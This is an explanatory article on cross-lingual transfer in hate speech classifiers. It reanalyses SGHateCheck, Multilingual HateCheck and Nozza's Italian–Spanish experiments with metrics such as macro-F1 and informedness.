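# Whether Multilingual Fine-Tuning Transfers to Hate Speech Detection in New Languages

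## Hate speech classifiers, fine-tuning and functional tests

Hate speech detectors automatically classify text as hateful or non-hateful. Online platforms use them to moderate posts, and researchers use them to study online hate. Most detectors now start out as general-purpose language models, which developers then fine-tune, or train further, on posts that people have labelled by hand. Labelled posts are plentiful in English but scarce in most other languages, so developers often fine-tune a model on the few languages they have labelled posts for and hope that it will also detect hate speech in the rest.

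*Cross-lingual Offensive Language Detection* (Jiang and Zubiaga, 2024) surveys 67 papers on this problem and catalogues the 82 datasets they used. One English dataset from 2017, drawn from Wikipedia, has 115,737 entries, while an Indonesian collection of tweets from the same year has 713.

The HateCheck family of tests, which supplies much of the evidence on transfer to new languages, uses a single definition of hate speech. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, define it as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. The protected characteristics are age, disability, gender identity, familial status, pregnancy, race, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation, a list that broadly follows British, American and European Union law. This definition is narrower than everyday usage. "I hate you" is abusive but non-hateful if it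 attacks a person for reasons unrelated to a protected group. Death wishes against capitalists are also non-hateful, because capitalists are not a protected group. Many datasets have finer labels, such as "offensive" or "abusive", and researchers who want a two-way task usually label everything except hate speech as non-hateful.

### From language model to classifier

A multilingual model learns languages during pretraining on unlabelled text. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) describes how Facebook AI trained XLM-R, a widely used model, on more than two terabytes of web text in 100 languages. The model was trained to predict hidden tokens (words or pieces of words) from the surrounding text. All 100 languages share one vocabulary of 250,000 tokens and one set of 550 million weights, the adjustable numbers inside the model.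 Meta's Llama models predict the next token instead of a hidden one, but they also use one set of weights for all languages.

To classify a sentence, the model splits it into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer (XLM-R has 24) then revises every token's vector in the light of the others. What comes out at the top is a vector h that represents the whole sentence. A small output layer, which the developer adds for the task, reduces h to a single score and converts the score into a probability:

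s = w·h + b

p(hateful) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. If p is above 0.5, the classifier labels the sentence hateful. Generative models can also classify the sentence by producing the label as a word, and the label then depends on the model's probabilities for the two words.

Fine-tuning sets w and b, and it also changes the layers underneath. The developer gives the model a few labelled examples at a time, measures how little probability it assigned to the correct labels, and adjusts the weights to increase that probability. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, to classify hate speech. For each of their larger languages, they used about 9,000 training examples, roughly half of them hateful. They trained in batches of eight for at most ten passes through the data, and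 ended training early if the score on a separate validation set stopped improving.

Full fine-tuning lets every weight move, which becomes expensive when there are billions of them. A common shortcut is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix, W₀, and trains only a correction to it, which it forces to be the product of two thin matrices:

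W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is small. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 8, the full matrix holds about 16.8 million weights, while B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. B starts at zero, so the model's output is unchanged at the first step. Hu and colleagues tested LoRA on eight English language tasks with RoBERTa-large, a model with 355 million weights. LoRA trained only 0.8 million weights and averaged 89.0, compared with 88.9 for full fine-tuning. Those tasks did not include transfer between languages. *SGHateCheck* (Ng, Prakash and colleagues, 2024), a test of detectors in the languages of Singapore, used LoRA for the larger models and full fine-tuning for the smallest.

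Both methods also affect how the model handles languages other than that of the examples. BA applies its correction to any text that enters the model, so a developer who fine-tunes on English posts also changes how the model handles Malay.

### Why examples in one language might help in another

Whether that change is useful depends on how similarly the model represents the same meaning in two languages. If an English insult and its Malay equivalent produce nearly the same vector h, an output layer fitted to the English insult will give both nearly the same score.

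Early experiments on other tasks were encouraging. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, fine-tuned Google's multilingual BERT, pretrained on 104 languages, in one language and tested it in another. Transfer worked even between languages with different scripts, and worked best between languages with similar structure, but it was systematically weak for some pairs. Conneau and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R on English examples of a reasoning task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy was 89.1% in English and averaged 80.9% over 15 languages, falling to 73.9% in Swahili and 73.8% in Urdu. Random guessing would give about 33%. However, this task favours transfer because its test sets are translations of one another, so the correct answer is the same in every language, whereas hate speech datasets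 come from different platforms and annotators.

Later work looked inside the models for the shared representations that such results suggest, and the most direct evidence comes from experiments that alter a model's internal activity. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of EuroLLM as it translated the word for "mill" between several pairs of languages, and averaged the recordings. They then inserted the average while the model was translating "skirt" from Estonian into French. This can make the model write "moulin", the French for mill, although none of the recordings involved French, so the model's representation of "mill" cannot be purely language-specific. How well a language connected to the shared space depended on its share of the pretraining text, and the model mostly failed at translation with Swahili and Welsh, which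 were not in that text.

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) found that English and other languages overlap mainly in the middle layers of LLaMA-3-8B, the model that Bokaei and colleagues fine-tuned. However, *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) compared matching English and Mandarin sentences and found almost no shared concepts in GPT-2, whose training text was mostly English. It found more in multilingual Llama and Qwen models.

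Sharing does not erase the differences between languages either. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) ran 400,000 sentences, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, through a small Llama model. At the bottom, middle and top layers, 98% or 99% of the sentence vectors were closer to the average for their own language than to the average for either of the others. So even in the middle layers, the vectors group more strongly by language than by content.

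The two sets of findings are compatible. As a rough simplification, suppose that h is the sum of a part m for the meaning and a part l for the language. The score becomes

s = w·m + w·l + b

The first term carries over to a new language. The second, a language offset, adds the same amount to every sentence in that language, and fine-tuning on other languages does not ensure that this amount is right. A classifier could therefore rank most hateful Hindi sentences above the non-hateful ones and still label far too many sentences hateful. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) reports errors of roughly this kind. A model fine-tuned on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese labelled too much as hateful in Hindi and Arabic and too little in Polish. It also labelled too little as hateful in Spanish, one of its training languages, so a language offset cannot be the whole explanation.

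### Counting the errors

Errors in the two directions do different harm. A missed attack leaves its target unprotected, and a false alarm silences someone who did nothing wrong. Take a classifier that has to label 100 test sentences, 70 hateful and 30 non-hateful, and suppose it does this:

| | Model's label: hateful | Model's label: non-hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful sentences (70) | 56 true positives (TP) | 14 false negatives (FN) |
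| Non-hateful sentences (30) | 18 false positives (FP) | 12 true negatives (TN) |

All the usual measures come from these four counts.

- Hateful recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 56/70 = 0.80. This is the share of hateful sentences that the model catches.
- Non-hateful accuracy = TN / (TN + FP) = 12/30 = 0.40. This is the share of harmless sentences that it leaves alone.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 56/74 = 0.76. When the model labels something hateful, this is how often it is right.
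- F1 for the hateful class = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 112/144 = 0.78.
- F1 for the non-hateful class = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) = 24/56 = 0.43.
- Macro-F1 = the plain average of the two F1 scores = 0.60.
- Informedness, or J = hateful recall + non-hateful accuracy − 1 = 0.80 + 0.40 − 1 = 0.20.

Macro-F1 is the most common summary in this literature, partly because it gives the smaller class the same weight as the larger one. J is rarer but easier to interpret, because its zero point has a fixed meaning. A model that ignores the text and labels a random share q of all sentences hateful will, on average, have a hateful recall of q and a non-hateful accuracy of 1 − q, and these always add up to 1. The other measures have no such fixed floor, as the same 100 sentences show:

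| | Hateful recall | Non-hateful accuracy | Overall accuracy | Macro-F1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier above | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Labels everything hateful | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Labels everything non-hateful | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0 |

The classifier has lower overall accuracy than a model that labels everything hateful. A model that labels everything non-hateful has a macro-F1 of 0.23, while one that picks either label at random with equal probability has a macro-F1 of 0.48, although neither can detect hate speech.

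### Held-out tests and functional suites

The standard way to obtain such scores is a held-out test, in which the researcher trains a model on part of a labelled dataset and tests it on the rest. The method's weakness is that both parts share the same gaps. Hate speech is rare in ordinary posts, so dataset builders search for it. The Portuguese dataset in the Multilingual HateCheck experiments, for instance, came from searches over 29 user profiles, 19 keywords and ten hashtags. If a group's name appears in such a dataset mostly in attacks on that group, a model can score well by treating the name itself as a sign of hate. The held-out posts will not expose this shortcut because they came from the same searches.

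A functional test suite is designed to expose it. The idea comes from software engineering, where testers check a program one ability at a time by feeding it inputs with known correct outputs. To choose which abilities to test in hate speech classifiers, the HateCheck team reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flag people who quote hateful posts in order to object to them. Of 59 candidate abilities, the team kept 29, which they call functionalities. Eighteen cover ways of expressing hate, including threats, slurs, dehumanising comparisons and deliberate misspellings. The other eleven cover harmless sentences that look like hate speech.

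The harmless cases differ only minimally from the hateful ones. The examples below are mildly worded, and the last two columns give the share of cases of each type that English-language models labelled correctly. The models are two versions of BERT fine-tuned on different collections of tweets, and Perspective, a commercial tool from Google's Jigsaw unit.

| Example | Correct label | BERT models | Perspective |
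|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate immigrants." | hateful | 89% and 91% | 99% |
| "I don't hate immigrants." | non-hateful | 13% and 12% | 4% |
| "Saying 'I hate immigrants' is hurtful." | non-hateful | 27% and 33% | 16% |

A rule that flags any sentence with "hate" near the name of a group would classify the first sentence correctly and the other two incorrectly, and the models' results look much like that rule's.

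Most of the test cases come from templates. The team wrote sentences with a slot, such as "I hate GROUP", and filled the slot with each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. This guarantees the same number of cases for each group and lets researchers compare results between groups on otherwise identical sentences. The team produced 3,495 cases from 460 templates and wrote another 406 individually. Five annotators checked every case. The team then dropped the doubtful cases and others from the same templates, leaving 3,728, of which 69% were hateful.

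The BERT models had reached a macro-F1 of 70.8 and 70.3 on held-out tweets, close to the best results of the time. On HateCheck they correctly labelled 75.5% and 65.5% of the hateful cases but only 36.0% and 48.5% of the non-hateful ones, which gives a J of 0.12 and 0.14. Perspective did better, at 0.38. SiftNinja, another commercial tool, labelled almost everything non-hateful and scored −0.04, slightly below the 0 expected from a classifier that ignores the text. These are old models, tested around the start of 2021, but newer models still show a gap between held-out and functional test results.

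Multilingual HateCheck extends the method to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. It has 36,582 cases, of which 69.7% are hateful and 88.6% come from templates. For each language, a native speaker with experience of hate speech research wrote the cases, starting from the English ones but free to change them where a literal translation would have sounded wrong. Templates needed more slots in languages with grammatical gender and case because, for example, a German sentence may need "der Jude" or "den Juden" depending on the verb. Each language has 27 functionalities, except Mandarin, which has 25. The team dropped reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of the ten languages, and added tests for local ways of disguising words, such as Arabic in Latin letters. The seven groups also vary by language, with lower-caste people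 included in the Hindi suite and indigenous people in the Spanish and Portuguese suites.

Three native speakers of each language reviewed every case. A majority disagreed with the intended label for under 1% of cases in Italian but 21% in French. The team attributed nearly all of these disagreements to reviewers misapplying the guidelines and kept every case. Because the cases were freely adapted for each language, scores are not strictly comparable across languages.

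Newer suites apply the same definition and templates to languages with fewer resources. SGHateCheck covers Singlish, Malay, Mandarin and Tamil. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) added Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Local experts chose the protected groups in light of each country's laws. Age, for example, is a protected category in the Thai and Vietnamese tests but not in the Indonesian ones.

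Röttger and colleagues used the multilingual suite to test the model they had fine-tuned on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets. Its macro-F1 in those languages was 84.7, 76.3 and 73.3 respectively on held-out tweets, and 69.5, 69.6 and 68.5 on the suite. In the seven languages for which the model had no labelled examples, suite scores ran from 58.1 in Hindi to 71.5 in Mandarin, and the Mandarin score was higher than any of the first three languages' suite scores. These results don't show how much the fine-tuning helped in the other seven languages.

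## What counts as transfer: the SGHateCheck experiment

Cross-lingual transfer is an improvement in a new language that comes from fine-tuning on labelled examples in other languages. For a test language t, it is the difference between two scores of the same model:

transfer to t = score in t after fine-tuning on other languages − score in t without that fine-tuning

A single high score supplies only the first term. Even a rise in the score can have causes other than transfer.

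### Four reasons for a higher score

Suppose a developer adds Malay and Mandarin examples to a set of English ones, and the model's average score over several languages goes up.

The rise may be transfer. For example, training on Malay posts that compare a group to vermin may have changed the model's weights so that it now recognises the same comparison in Tamil, for which it has no labelled examples.

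The gain may also come from direct training. If the average includes Malay and Mandarin, the new examples may have helped only in those two languages.

A high score can also reflect knowledge from pretraining. A generative model's pretraining data includes a great deal of abuse and writing about abuse, so the model may label Tamil sentences fairly well without any fine-tuning. To rule this out, researchers need to test the same model before fine-tuning. The check matters less for a model such as multilingual BERT (mBERT), because its output layer starts with random weights and its labels before fine-tuning are no better than chance.

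Finally, the model may just have become more likely to answer "hateful". In the simplified formula s = w·m + w·l + b, fine-tuning can raise the constant b or the language offset w·l without changing the meaning term w·m. More hateful sentences then cross the 0.5 threshold, but so do more harmless ones. This can raise the test score considerably because seven in ten cases in the test suite are hateful.

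Even real transfer may carry over less than it seems to. *Analyzing the Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Transfer in Multilingual Language Models* (Rajaee and Monz, 2024) reports fine-tuning multilingual models on examples with shuffled words, then testing them on normal sentences. Scores in other languages dropped only slightly, although shuffled sentences contain little of the linguistic knowledge that the tasks were meant to require. Rajaee and Monz concluded that models mostly carry over surface patterns and biases in the data, especially to low-resource languages. Their tasks were reasoning, paraphrase and question answering, but a hate speech classifier could carry over a shortcut in the same way, for example by flagging any insult near the name of a group. This is still transfer by the definition above, although a functional suite penalises it.

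### The design of SGHateCheck

SGHateCheck is well suited to separating these explanations because it tests the same five models after two kinds of fine-tuning, in languages that relate to the training data in different ways.

For SGHateCheck, Ng and colleagues adapted HateCheck's English templates into Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English), Malay and Tamil. Bilingual translators accepted, corrected or replaced drafts from ChatGPT and Google Translate. The Tamil translators wrote more templates by hand (227) than they took from ChatGPT (193). The Mandarin templates came from Multilingual HateCheck and were also revised. Local experts chose the groups and slurs to fill the templates, which yielded 21,152 cases. Native speakers checked 10,926 of these, and the team kept the 10,394 on which a majority agreed with the intended label. Each Tamil case had two annotators, compared with three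 in the other languages, so any disagreement left no majority. The team dropped 375 of 2,851 Tamil cases, compared with 41 of 2,974 in Singlish.

The five models had very different pretraining. mBERT was pretrained on all the languages in the suite. Meta's Llama 2 was trained mostly on English. Mistral 7B's developers did not disclose its training text. SEA-LION and SeaLLM are models for Southeast Asia, and SeaLLM is built on Llama 2. All but mBERT have about seven billion weights.

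The team fine-tuned each model twice, once on EngSet and once on MultiSet. EngSet combines two English collections, Twitter Hate and HateXplain. MultiSet contains the same English posts plus a Malay collection, HateM, and a Mandarin one from *COLD*. Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) gathered the Mandarin posts from the Chinese platforms Zhihu and Weibo.

| Collection | Language | Examples | Share with the positive label | Used in |
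|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter Hate | English | 16,038 | 31% | both sets |
| HateXplain | English | about 15,400 | about 30% | both sets |
| HateM | Malay | 4,892 | 39% | MultiSet |
| COLD | Mandarin | 25,726 | 50% | MultiSet |

Malay, Mandarin and Tamil are all new languages for a model fine-tuned on EngSet, but only Tamil is new for a model fine-tuned on MultiSet. Singlish is an awkward case because neither set contains labelled Singlish, but both contain a lot of English.

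### The results by language

The table gives averages over the five models, with results after fine-tuning on EngSet listed before those for MultiSet. Ng and colleagues reported the first three measures, and J can be calculated from them.

| | Hateful recall | Non-hateful accuracy | Macro-F1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singlish | 0.277 → 0.455 | 0.952 → 0.842 | 0.404 → 0.507 | 0.229 → 0.297 |
| Malay | 0.087 → 0.502 | 0.991 → 0.705 | 0.309 → 0.536 | 0.078 → 0.207 |
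| Mandarin | 0.060 → 0.636 | 0.996 → 0.624 | 0.263 → 0.585 | 0.056 → 0.260 |
| Tamil | 0.008 → 0.058 | 0.986 → 0.965 | 0.252 → 0.291 | −0.006 → 0.023 |
| Average | 0.108 → 0.413 | 0.981 → 0.784 | 0.307 → 0.480 | 0.089 → 0.197 |

After English fine-tuning, the models labelled almost all cases outside Singlish as non-hateful. They caught 6% of the hateful Mandarin cases and under 1% of the Tamil ones. MultiSet raised average recall almost fourfold and average macro-F1 by 0.173.

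Most of that rise comes from direct training. Mandarin and Malay, the two languages that MultiSet adds, account for 79% of it, while Tamil accounts for 6%. Ng and colleagues linked the benefit of more varied training data to the theory that cross-lingual transfer improves models, though they noted that the improvement in Tamil was minimal. They also suggested that the high Mandarin score showed better generalisation to that language. But Mandarin posts make up about two-fifths of MultiSet, so one would expect a good Mandarin score even without transfer.

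Mandarin's lead also depends on the measure. It has the highest macro-F1 after MultiSet, but Singlish has the highest J. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows the same kind of disagreement between the two measures. One of its classifiers caught 76% of violations and cleared 85% of acceptable texts, and another caught 57% and cleared 92%. The first has the higher J, at 0.61 against 0.49, but the second has the higher macro-F1, because only 8.3% of the texts were violations and false alarms therefore lowered precision sharply. If recall and non-hateful accuracy stay the same, J does too, but macro-F1 still changes with the mix of hateful and non-hateful cases in the test.

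### How much guessing would earn

The macro-F1 scores are easier to judge next to those of classifiers that ignore the text. The published accuracies imply that 31.8% of the Tamil cases are non-hateful. A model that labels every case non-hateful then has an F1 of 0 for the hateful class, and for the other class

F1 = 2 × 0.318 / (1 + 0.318) = 0.483

so its macro-F1 is 0.241. The Tamil average therefore moved from 0.011 above this floor to 0.050 above it. The same calculation for the other languages, with a coin toss added for comparison, gives:

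| | Always "non-hateful" | After EngSet | After MultiSet | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singlish | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Malay | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Mandarin | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Tamil | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.48 |

Averaged over the four languages, tossing a coin would give a macro-F1 of about 0.47, and the MultiSet models scored 0.48. But the models were not just guessing, since their J averaged 0.197 and a coin's is 0, so macro-F1 is a poor guide here. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) points out that macro-F1 does not strictly correct for chance, whereas the plain average of the two recalls does. That average is (J + 1) / 2, so it carries the same information as J.

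Greater readiness to answer "hateful" could by itself account for nearly three-quarters of the Mandarin gain in macro-F1. If 61% of the "non-hateful" answers in the Mandarin results after EngSet were changed to "hateful" at random, recall would rise from 0.060 to 0.636, the same as after MultiSet. Macro-F1 would rise from 0.26 to about 0.50, even though non-hateful accuracy would fall to 0.386 and J would fall from 0.056 to 0.022. The actual models had a non-hateful accuracy of 0.624 at that recall, and random relabelling cannot explain the difference between 0.624 and 0.386.

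According to *Evaluation* (2020), a system that makes an informed decision in a share J of cases and guesses in the rest has an informedness of J. The Tamil average after MultiSet is therefore equivalent to deciding 2.3% of cases on their content and guessing the other 97.7%. Collot and colleagues add that J affects comparisons of how common hate speech is in two places. If the true shares differ by ten percentage points, a classifier will on average measure a difference of J times ten points, which is 2.6 points at the Mandarin level and about 0.2 points at the Tamil level.

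### A better ranking or a lower bar

J also has a limitation that matters for this experiment, because its value depends on the threshold a model uses to separate the two labels.

If a model labels a Mandarin case "hateful" only when it gives that label a high probability, it catches few hateful cases and raises few false alarms. Lowering the cut-off increases both. J is hateful recall minus the false-alarm rate, so it cannot exceed recall. The EngSet models' recall in Mandarin was 0.060, and their J was 0.056, close to the maximum possible at that recall. When they answered "hateful" in Mandarin, they were nearly always right.

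The models may therefore have ranked the Mandarin cases quite well but set the cut-off far too high. In each of Singlish, Malay and Mandarin, a single ranking with two different cut-offs could produce both the EngSet and MultiSet averages. The labelled Malay and Mandarin posts may have taught the models something about hate speech in those languages, or they may mainly have corrected the language offset. Neither averages over five models nor yes-or-no labels can settle this. That would require the probabilities behind the labels, from which one could compute J at every cut-off.

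If the English model's ranking was already good, a developer could have kept that model and used a modest number of labelled Mandarin posts to choose a better cut-off, instead of training on 25,726 of them.

The English results also suggest that the models labelled text hateful more readily after MultiSet. On held-out HateXplain posts, Ng and colleagues found that Mistral's F1 fell from 0.756 after EngSet to 0.704 after MultiSet, and SeaLLM's from 0.725 to 0.657, while Llama 2 and mBERT barely changed. In Singlish, the closest thing to English in the suite, the five-model averages for macro-F1 and J both rose. That rise counts against explaining the HateXplain drops as interference, a loss in one language from adding examples in others. About 30% of HateXplain posts are hateful, compared with 78% of the Singlish cases, so a model that labels text hateful more often will tend to score lower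 on HateXplain and higher on Singlish.

The Singlish gain is still interesting because J rose from 0.229 to 0.297 with no extra English examples. The Malay and Mandarin posts must have caused it somehow, perhaps partly because Singlish borrows from both Malay and Chinese. But a lower threshold for labeling posts hateful could have produced this gain too.

### Tamil, the only new language

Only the Tamil results show how MultiSet affected a language absent from both training sets. These results differ widely between models, which the average doesn't show. This table gives J after MultiSet, with Tamil recall in the last column.

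| | Singlish | Malay | Mandarin | Tamil | Tamil recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.599 | 0.306 | 0.466 | 0.077 | 0.198 |
| SeaLLM | 0.480 | 0.442 | 0.435 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Llama 2 | 0.328 | 0.150 | 0.339 | −0.001 | 0.000 |
| mBERT | 0.078 | 0.155 | 0.047 | 0.041 | 0.089 |
| SEA-LION | 0.005 | −0.012 | 0.013 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Mistral found about one in five hateful Tamil cases and mBERT about one in eleven. The other three found next to none.

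For Llama 2 and SeaLLM, the likely reason is that they could hardly process Tamil. *MEXA* (2024) reproduces Meta's list of the languages that made up more than 0.005% of Llama 2's pretraining text. Chinese is on it, at 0.13%, but Tamil is not. Llama 2's vocabulary also has very few Tamil characters, according to *Tamil-Llama* (2023), so the model has to spell out most Tamil text in bytes. With 16,000 added Tamil tokens, the same text needs only a fifth to a quarter as many tokens. SeaLLM was built from Llama 2, and its developers do not list Tamil among the languages used in its further training. If a model cannot usefully represent what a Tamil sentence means, training on Malay or Mandarin examples cannot help it detect hate speech in Tamil.

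Malay was not on Meta's list either, yet Llama 2 reached a J of 0.150 in Malay when the training set included labelled Malay posts. Malay uses the Latin alphabet, and its close relative Indonesian was on the list. *MEXA* also measured how closely sentences in other languages align with their English translations inside a model. In Llama 2, Malay scored 0.17 and English 0.48. In a version of Mistral 7B, Malay scored 0.81 and English 0.84, which fits Mistral's higher J in Malay.

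SEA-LION, by contrast, was pretrained on plenty of Tamil. AI Singapore's *sea-lion-7b* model card lists 10.2 billion Tamil tokens, or 1.04% of the training text, more than three times the share for Malay. But fine-tuning failed to make SEA-LION a working classifier. It scored close to zero in every language, and its F1 on held-out English posts was 0.192 even after fine-tuning on MultiSet. Since it had little to transfer, its zero in Tamil doesn't prove that pretraining in a language is not enough for transfer.

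SEA-LION also distorts the comparison between the two training sets. After fine-tuning on EngSet, it gave unusable output (blank or a repetition of the prompt) for 1,979 Tamil cases and 1,693 Mandarin ones. After MultiSet, this happened once. The average Tamil recall of 0.008 shows that these outputs did not count as "hateful". If they counted as "non-hateful", SEA-LION's failures to answer look like caution in the averages, and part of the improvement with MultiSet comes only from SEA-LION starting to answer.

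That leaves Mistral and mBERT as the main evidence of transfer to Tamil, and Mistral's results are unusual. It caught 47% of the cases in which hate carries over into a second sentence, but only 4% of the plain statements of strong hatred, which are normally among the easiest to detect. It also flagged 44% of the harmless sentences that quote hate speech in order to condemn it. Mistral may have been responding to the length or layout of the text more than to its meaning. However, it flagged under 1% of neutral sentences that name a group, so the group names alone did not trigger it.

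A recall of zero is also weaker evidence of failed transfer than it looks. Llama 2 classified almost no Tamil sentences as hateful, and with a threshold that high, J has to be about zero however well the model ranks the sentences. The Tamil results show that these classifiers were useless in Tamil as they stood, but not that no knowledge had transferred.

In Mandarin, where the models did have labelled examples, the improvement is real but uneven. Mistral caught 93% of hateful cases and correctly classified 99% of neutral sentences about protected groups as non-hateful. But Mistral and SeaLLM both misclassified every Mandarin case in which someone quotes hate speech to denounce it. COLD contains posts against prejudice, which Deng and colleagues labelled non-offensive, but the models evidently did not learn to handle quotations from them. Held-out test scores did not reveal such problems.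 mBERT had the highest F1 of the five models on held-out COLD posts, at 0.781, but a J of only 0.047 on the Mandarin suite.

### Whether the gains are modest

Ng and colleagues called the gains from multilingual fine-tuning "modest". That is a defensible description of the average, since J more than doubled but only reached 0.197. The word fits individual languages less well. In Mandarin, average J rose by 0.204, and Mistral and SeaLLM reached well above 0.4, which is a substantial benefit from direct training. In Tamil, "modest" is too generous, because J rose by 0.029 and nearly all of that came from two models.

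Nor can the experiment attribute these changes to the number of languages. MultiSet differs from EngSet in several other respects:

- It is about twice as large, with roughly 62,000 examples instead of 31,400. Another 30,600 English posts might also have changed the Tamil scores.
- It adds new platforms, Zhihu and Weibo, with other topics and styles of abuse.
- The share of examples with the positive label rises from about 30% to about 39%. A model that learns how common "hateful" is in its training data will say it more often, in any language.
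- The labels mean different things. HateXplain has a separate "offensive" label, which Ng and colleagues counted as non-hateful. COLD's positive label is "offensive" and includes attacks on individuals. MultiSet therefore teaches the models to leave offensive English posts alone and to flag offensive Mandarin ones.

The last two differences push the models towards predicting "hateful", and the results moved in that direction in every language. MultiSet also adds Malay and Mandarin at the same time, so their separate effects are unknown.

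A cleaner test would replace half of the English posts with Malay or Mandarin ones without changing the total size, the share of hateful labels or the definition of hate speech. It would also need each model's scores before fine-tuning, which SGHateCheck does not report. Without them, one cannot tell whether English fine-tuning helped in Malay, Mandarin and Tamil, or whether it suppressed correct answers the generative models would otherwise have given.

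That missing baseline has become more important with newer models. The five models in this experiment date from 2023 or earlier, and their scores are out of date. *SEAHateCheck* tested twelve later models on the same Tamil cases without any fine-tuning and reported F1 scores from about 55 to 86 out of 100. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, and newer models have since overtaken it. If a researcher fine-tuned a model of that kind on English posts and reported a Tamil score of 80, the model could have scored higher before fine-tuning.

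## Training on one language and testing on another

SGHateCheck's larger training set added Malay and Mandarin together, so the separate effect of each language is unknown. Fine-tuning a model on one language and testing it on another avoids this problem, and researchers have studied transfer this way for years.

### Taboo interjections in Italian and Spanish

*Investigating cross-lingual training for offensive language detection* cites several early studies in which models trained on one language and tested on another did worse than models trained on the test language. Nozza (2021) found a reason for part of this gap in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*.

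Nozza fine-tuned mBERT on English, Italian and Spanish social media posts, with separate datasets for hate against immigrants and hate against women. Transfer between languages worked fairly well for hate against immigrants. The Italian model reached a macro-F1 of 66.6 out of 100 on Spanish posts, compared with 63.0 for the Spanish model. Transfer often failed for hate against women, where the Spanish model scored 33.7 on Italian posts and the Italian model scored 80.8.

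Swearing was the main reason models did poorly on a language they had not been trained on. Italians exclaim "porca puttana", literally "pig" and "slut", when something annoys them, as in a tweet asking how anyone could break a washing machine. The literal words insult women, but speakers rarely mean the phrase that way. Phrases of this kind appeared in 294 of the 1,000 Italian test tweets. The Italian model labelled 291 of them correctly, while a model with no Italian training examples labelled only 9 correctly. In Spanish, 627 of the 799 test tweets contained "puta", which can be a misogynistic insult or just a swear word. The Spanish model labelled 514 of these correctly, and a model with no Spanish training examples labelled 365 correctly.

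In the simplified formula s = w·m + w·l + b, this is an error in the meaning term. The model gives the phrase a high score based on its literal meaning, so harmless tweets score about as high as hateful ones, and moving the threshold would not separate them.

The test sets overstate the problem, though, because their builders searched for posts containing these words, which are far less common in ordinary Italian posts. The remedy also required little data. When Nozza added a random 1% of the Italian training tweets, about 25, to the English and Spanish ones, the score in Italian rose from 44.0 to 66.0.

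In another check, Nozza removed the interjections from the training data, and the score for training on English and testing on Italian rose from 44.9 to 66.2. This result is harder to interpret because the English tweets are very unlikely to have contained Italian interjections. Perhaps the test tweets changed too, in which case part of the gain comes from an easier test.

Montariol, Riabi and Seddah (2022), in *Multilingual Auxiliary Tasks Training*, repeated the experiment under stricter conditions. They cut every dataset to 2,591 tweets, drew new random splits into training and test sets, and averaged five runs. The new splits mattered because Nozza's English model for hate against immigrants had latched onto hashtags such as #SendThemBack and scored only 36.8 in its own language. These are the macro-F1 scores for mBERT in both studies:

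| Training → test | Women, Nozza | Women, retest | Immigrants, Nozza | Immigrants, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → English | 55.9 | 75.2 | 36.8 | 72.5 |
| Spanish → Spanish | 83.9 | 76.9 | 63.0 | 80.9 |
| Italian → Italian | 80.8 | 88.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 |
| English → Spanish | 54.6 | 41.7 | 63.3 | 48.5 |
| English → Italian | 44.9 | 43.4 | 59.0 | 63.8 |
| Spanish → English | 55.8 | 54.5 | 59.6 | 59.4 |
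| Spanish → Italian | 33.7 | 40.5 | 68.3 | 58.5 |
| Italian → English | 54.5 | 46.3 | 63.5 | 62.8 |
| Italian → Spanish | 46.3 | 53.6 | 66.6 | 54.8 |

Transfer still failed for hate against women and now also looked poor for hate against immigrants in Spanish. Nozza's results had not shown this second gap between transfer and in-language scores because the in-language score was weak.

Better pretraining improved transfer. XLM-T, a version of XLM-R further pretrained on 200 million tweets, scored 60.6 on detecting hate against women when trained on English and tested on Italian, 17 points above mBERT. Montariol and colleagues also tried to teach XLM-R more about each language by training it on sentiment analysis or name recognition alongside hate speech detection. This raised the average transfer score by about 1.5 points for hate against immigrants but lowered it by 3.9 and 2.5 points for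 hate against women.

On the HateCheck suites, transferred models fell furthest behind those trained in the target language on slur cases, by 14.7 points when trained on hate against immigrants and 17.2 when trained on hate against women. On profanity cases, however, the transferred models for hate against women scored 18.3 points higher. In-language training on tweets full of harmless swearing may have led models to treat swearing as harmless wherever it appeared.

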